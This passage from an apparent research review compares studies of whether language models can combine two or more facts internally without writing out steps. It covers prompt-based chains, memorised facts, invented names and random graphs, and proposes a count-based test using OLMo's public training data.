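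A low score here therefore shows that a model hasn't learned to follow a reference through a text without writing out the steps. It is little evidence of whether the same model could combine two facts that it knows well. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is the same size, had both facts in its weights when Balesni and colleagues tested it on two-hop questions that joined an invented fact to a natural one, and it answered about 20% of them correctly.

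Larger models don't have this trouble when both facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron chains of facts that used invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% with four hops, 58% with five and 29% with six. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could follow two or three hops perfectly when the prompt contained a full lookup table for each hop and repeated everything several times.

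These models differ from Allen-Zhu's in training as well as size. His were base models, which had only been pretrained, while models that people use in practice are also trained extensively on questions and reasoning. He says larger models may well learn the skill.

The form of the prompt matters too, even for large models. In another test, Detkov and colleagues listed the links of a random graph with 50 to 60 points and asked the models to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. The three models that had followed every two-hop chain succeeded only 9% to 40% of the time. By a rough calculation, a random guess would be right about 14% of the time. In the chains, the question specifies a relation at each step, and only one fact fits it. In the graph, each point has three neighbours on average, the question doesn't specify which to follow, and the model has to avoid points that are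 also one step away.

On six-hop chains, models scored 36% to 71% when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, 4% to 29% when it used invented names, and 2% to 6% from memory alone. Detkov and colleagues attribute the improvement with real names to the models being able to draw on both the prompt and memory. But real names also make shortcuts possible again. If a chain starts with a French film and only one of the 17 chains ends with something French, a model can pick the right ending without following the links.

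Allen-Zhu advises putting simple two-hop examples into the pretraining data early, while the model is still acquiring its knowledge. This agrees with the experiments on made-up graphs, in which models trained without two-hop examples didn't learn to compose. His experiments don't test the advice directly, since none of the 64 models trained on such a mixture.

### General composition or practice with familiar facts

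Frontier models may succeed at two-step questions because they have a general procedure for joining any two facts they know, or because pretraining has given them practice using each of an enormous number of particular facts as both the first step and the second.

Greenblatt's questions are good evidence that models can combine facts they have not read together. It is very unlikely that any document states who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, and guessing would rarely give the right name. Questions that join an invented fact to a natural one are also evidence of this, because no document can contain the combination. The new fact can even come second, as when OLMo learned who the mayor of Tokyo was and could then apply this to a description of the city.

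But the transformers trained on made-up graphs answered nearly all new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations during training, and none that relied on facts seen only on their own. Greenblatt's questions may all use facts of the kind already seen in combinations, because chemical elements by number, states by order of admission and prize winners by year are among the most repeated facts on the web, and text often refers to them through descriptions. Nobody outside the company can check this for a model whose training data is secret.

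The gap between countries (80%) and years (5%) is also evidence against a fully general procedure. If a model could use any entity it had identified to look up any fact it knew, the type of entity shouldn't matter this much, and fine-tuned models shouldn't fail completely when both facts are invented. However, the invented-fact tests used older models than Gemini 3 Pro.

Accuracy could fall with each further hop whether a model has a general procedure or depends on practice. A model with a general procedure would still run out of layers, and one that depends on practice would have seen fewer long chains in its training text. The improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro is equally ambiguous, since newer models tend to have both better training and more of it.

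Large models most likely do something between memorisation and general composition. They seem to carry out a second lookup on an entity that the question doesn't name, but how well this works depends on how familiar the entity is and how often the model has had to use it this way.

A model with public training text, such as OLMo, would allow a more direct test. Researchers could count how often each fact follows a description of its head entity instead of the entity's name, as in "the country where she was born has two official languages". They could then compare two-hop accuracy on facts that the model recalls equally well when asked directly but that differ in this count. Accuracy should be about the same across these facts if composition is general, but much lower for facts that almost always follow the entity's name if composition depends on practice.
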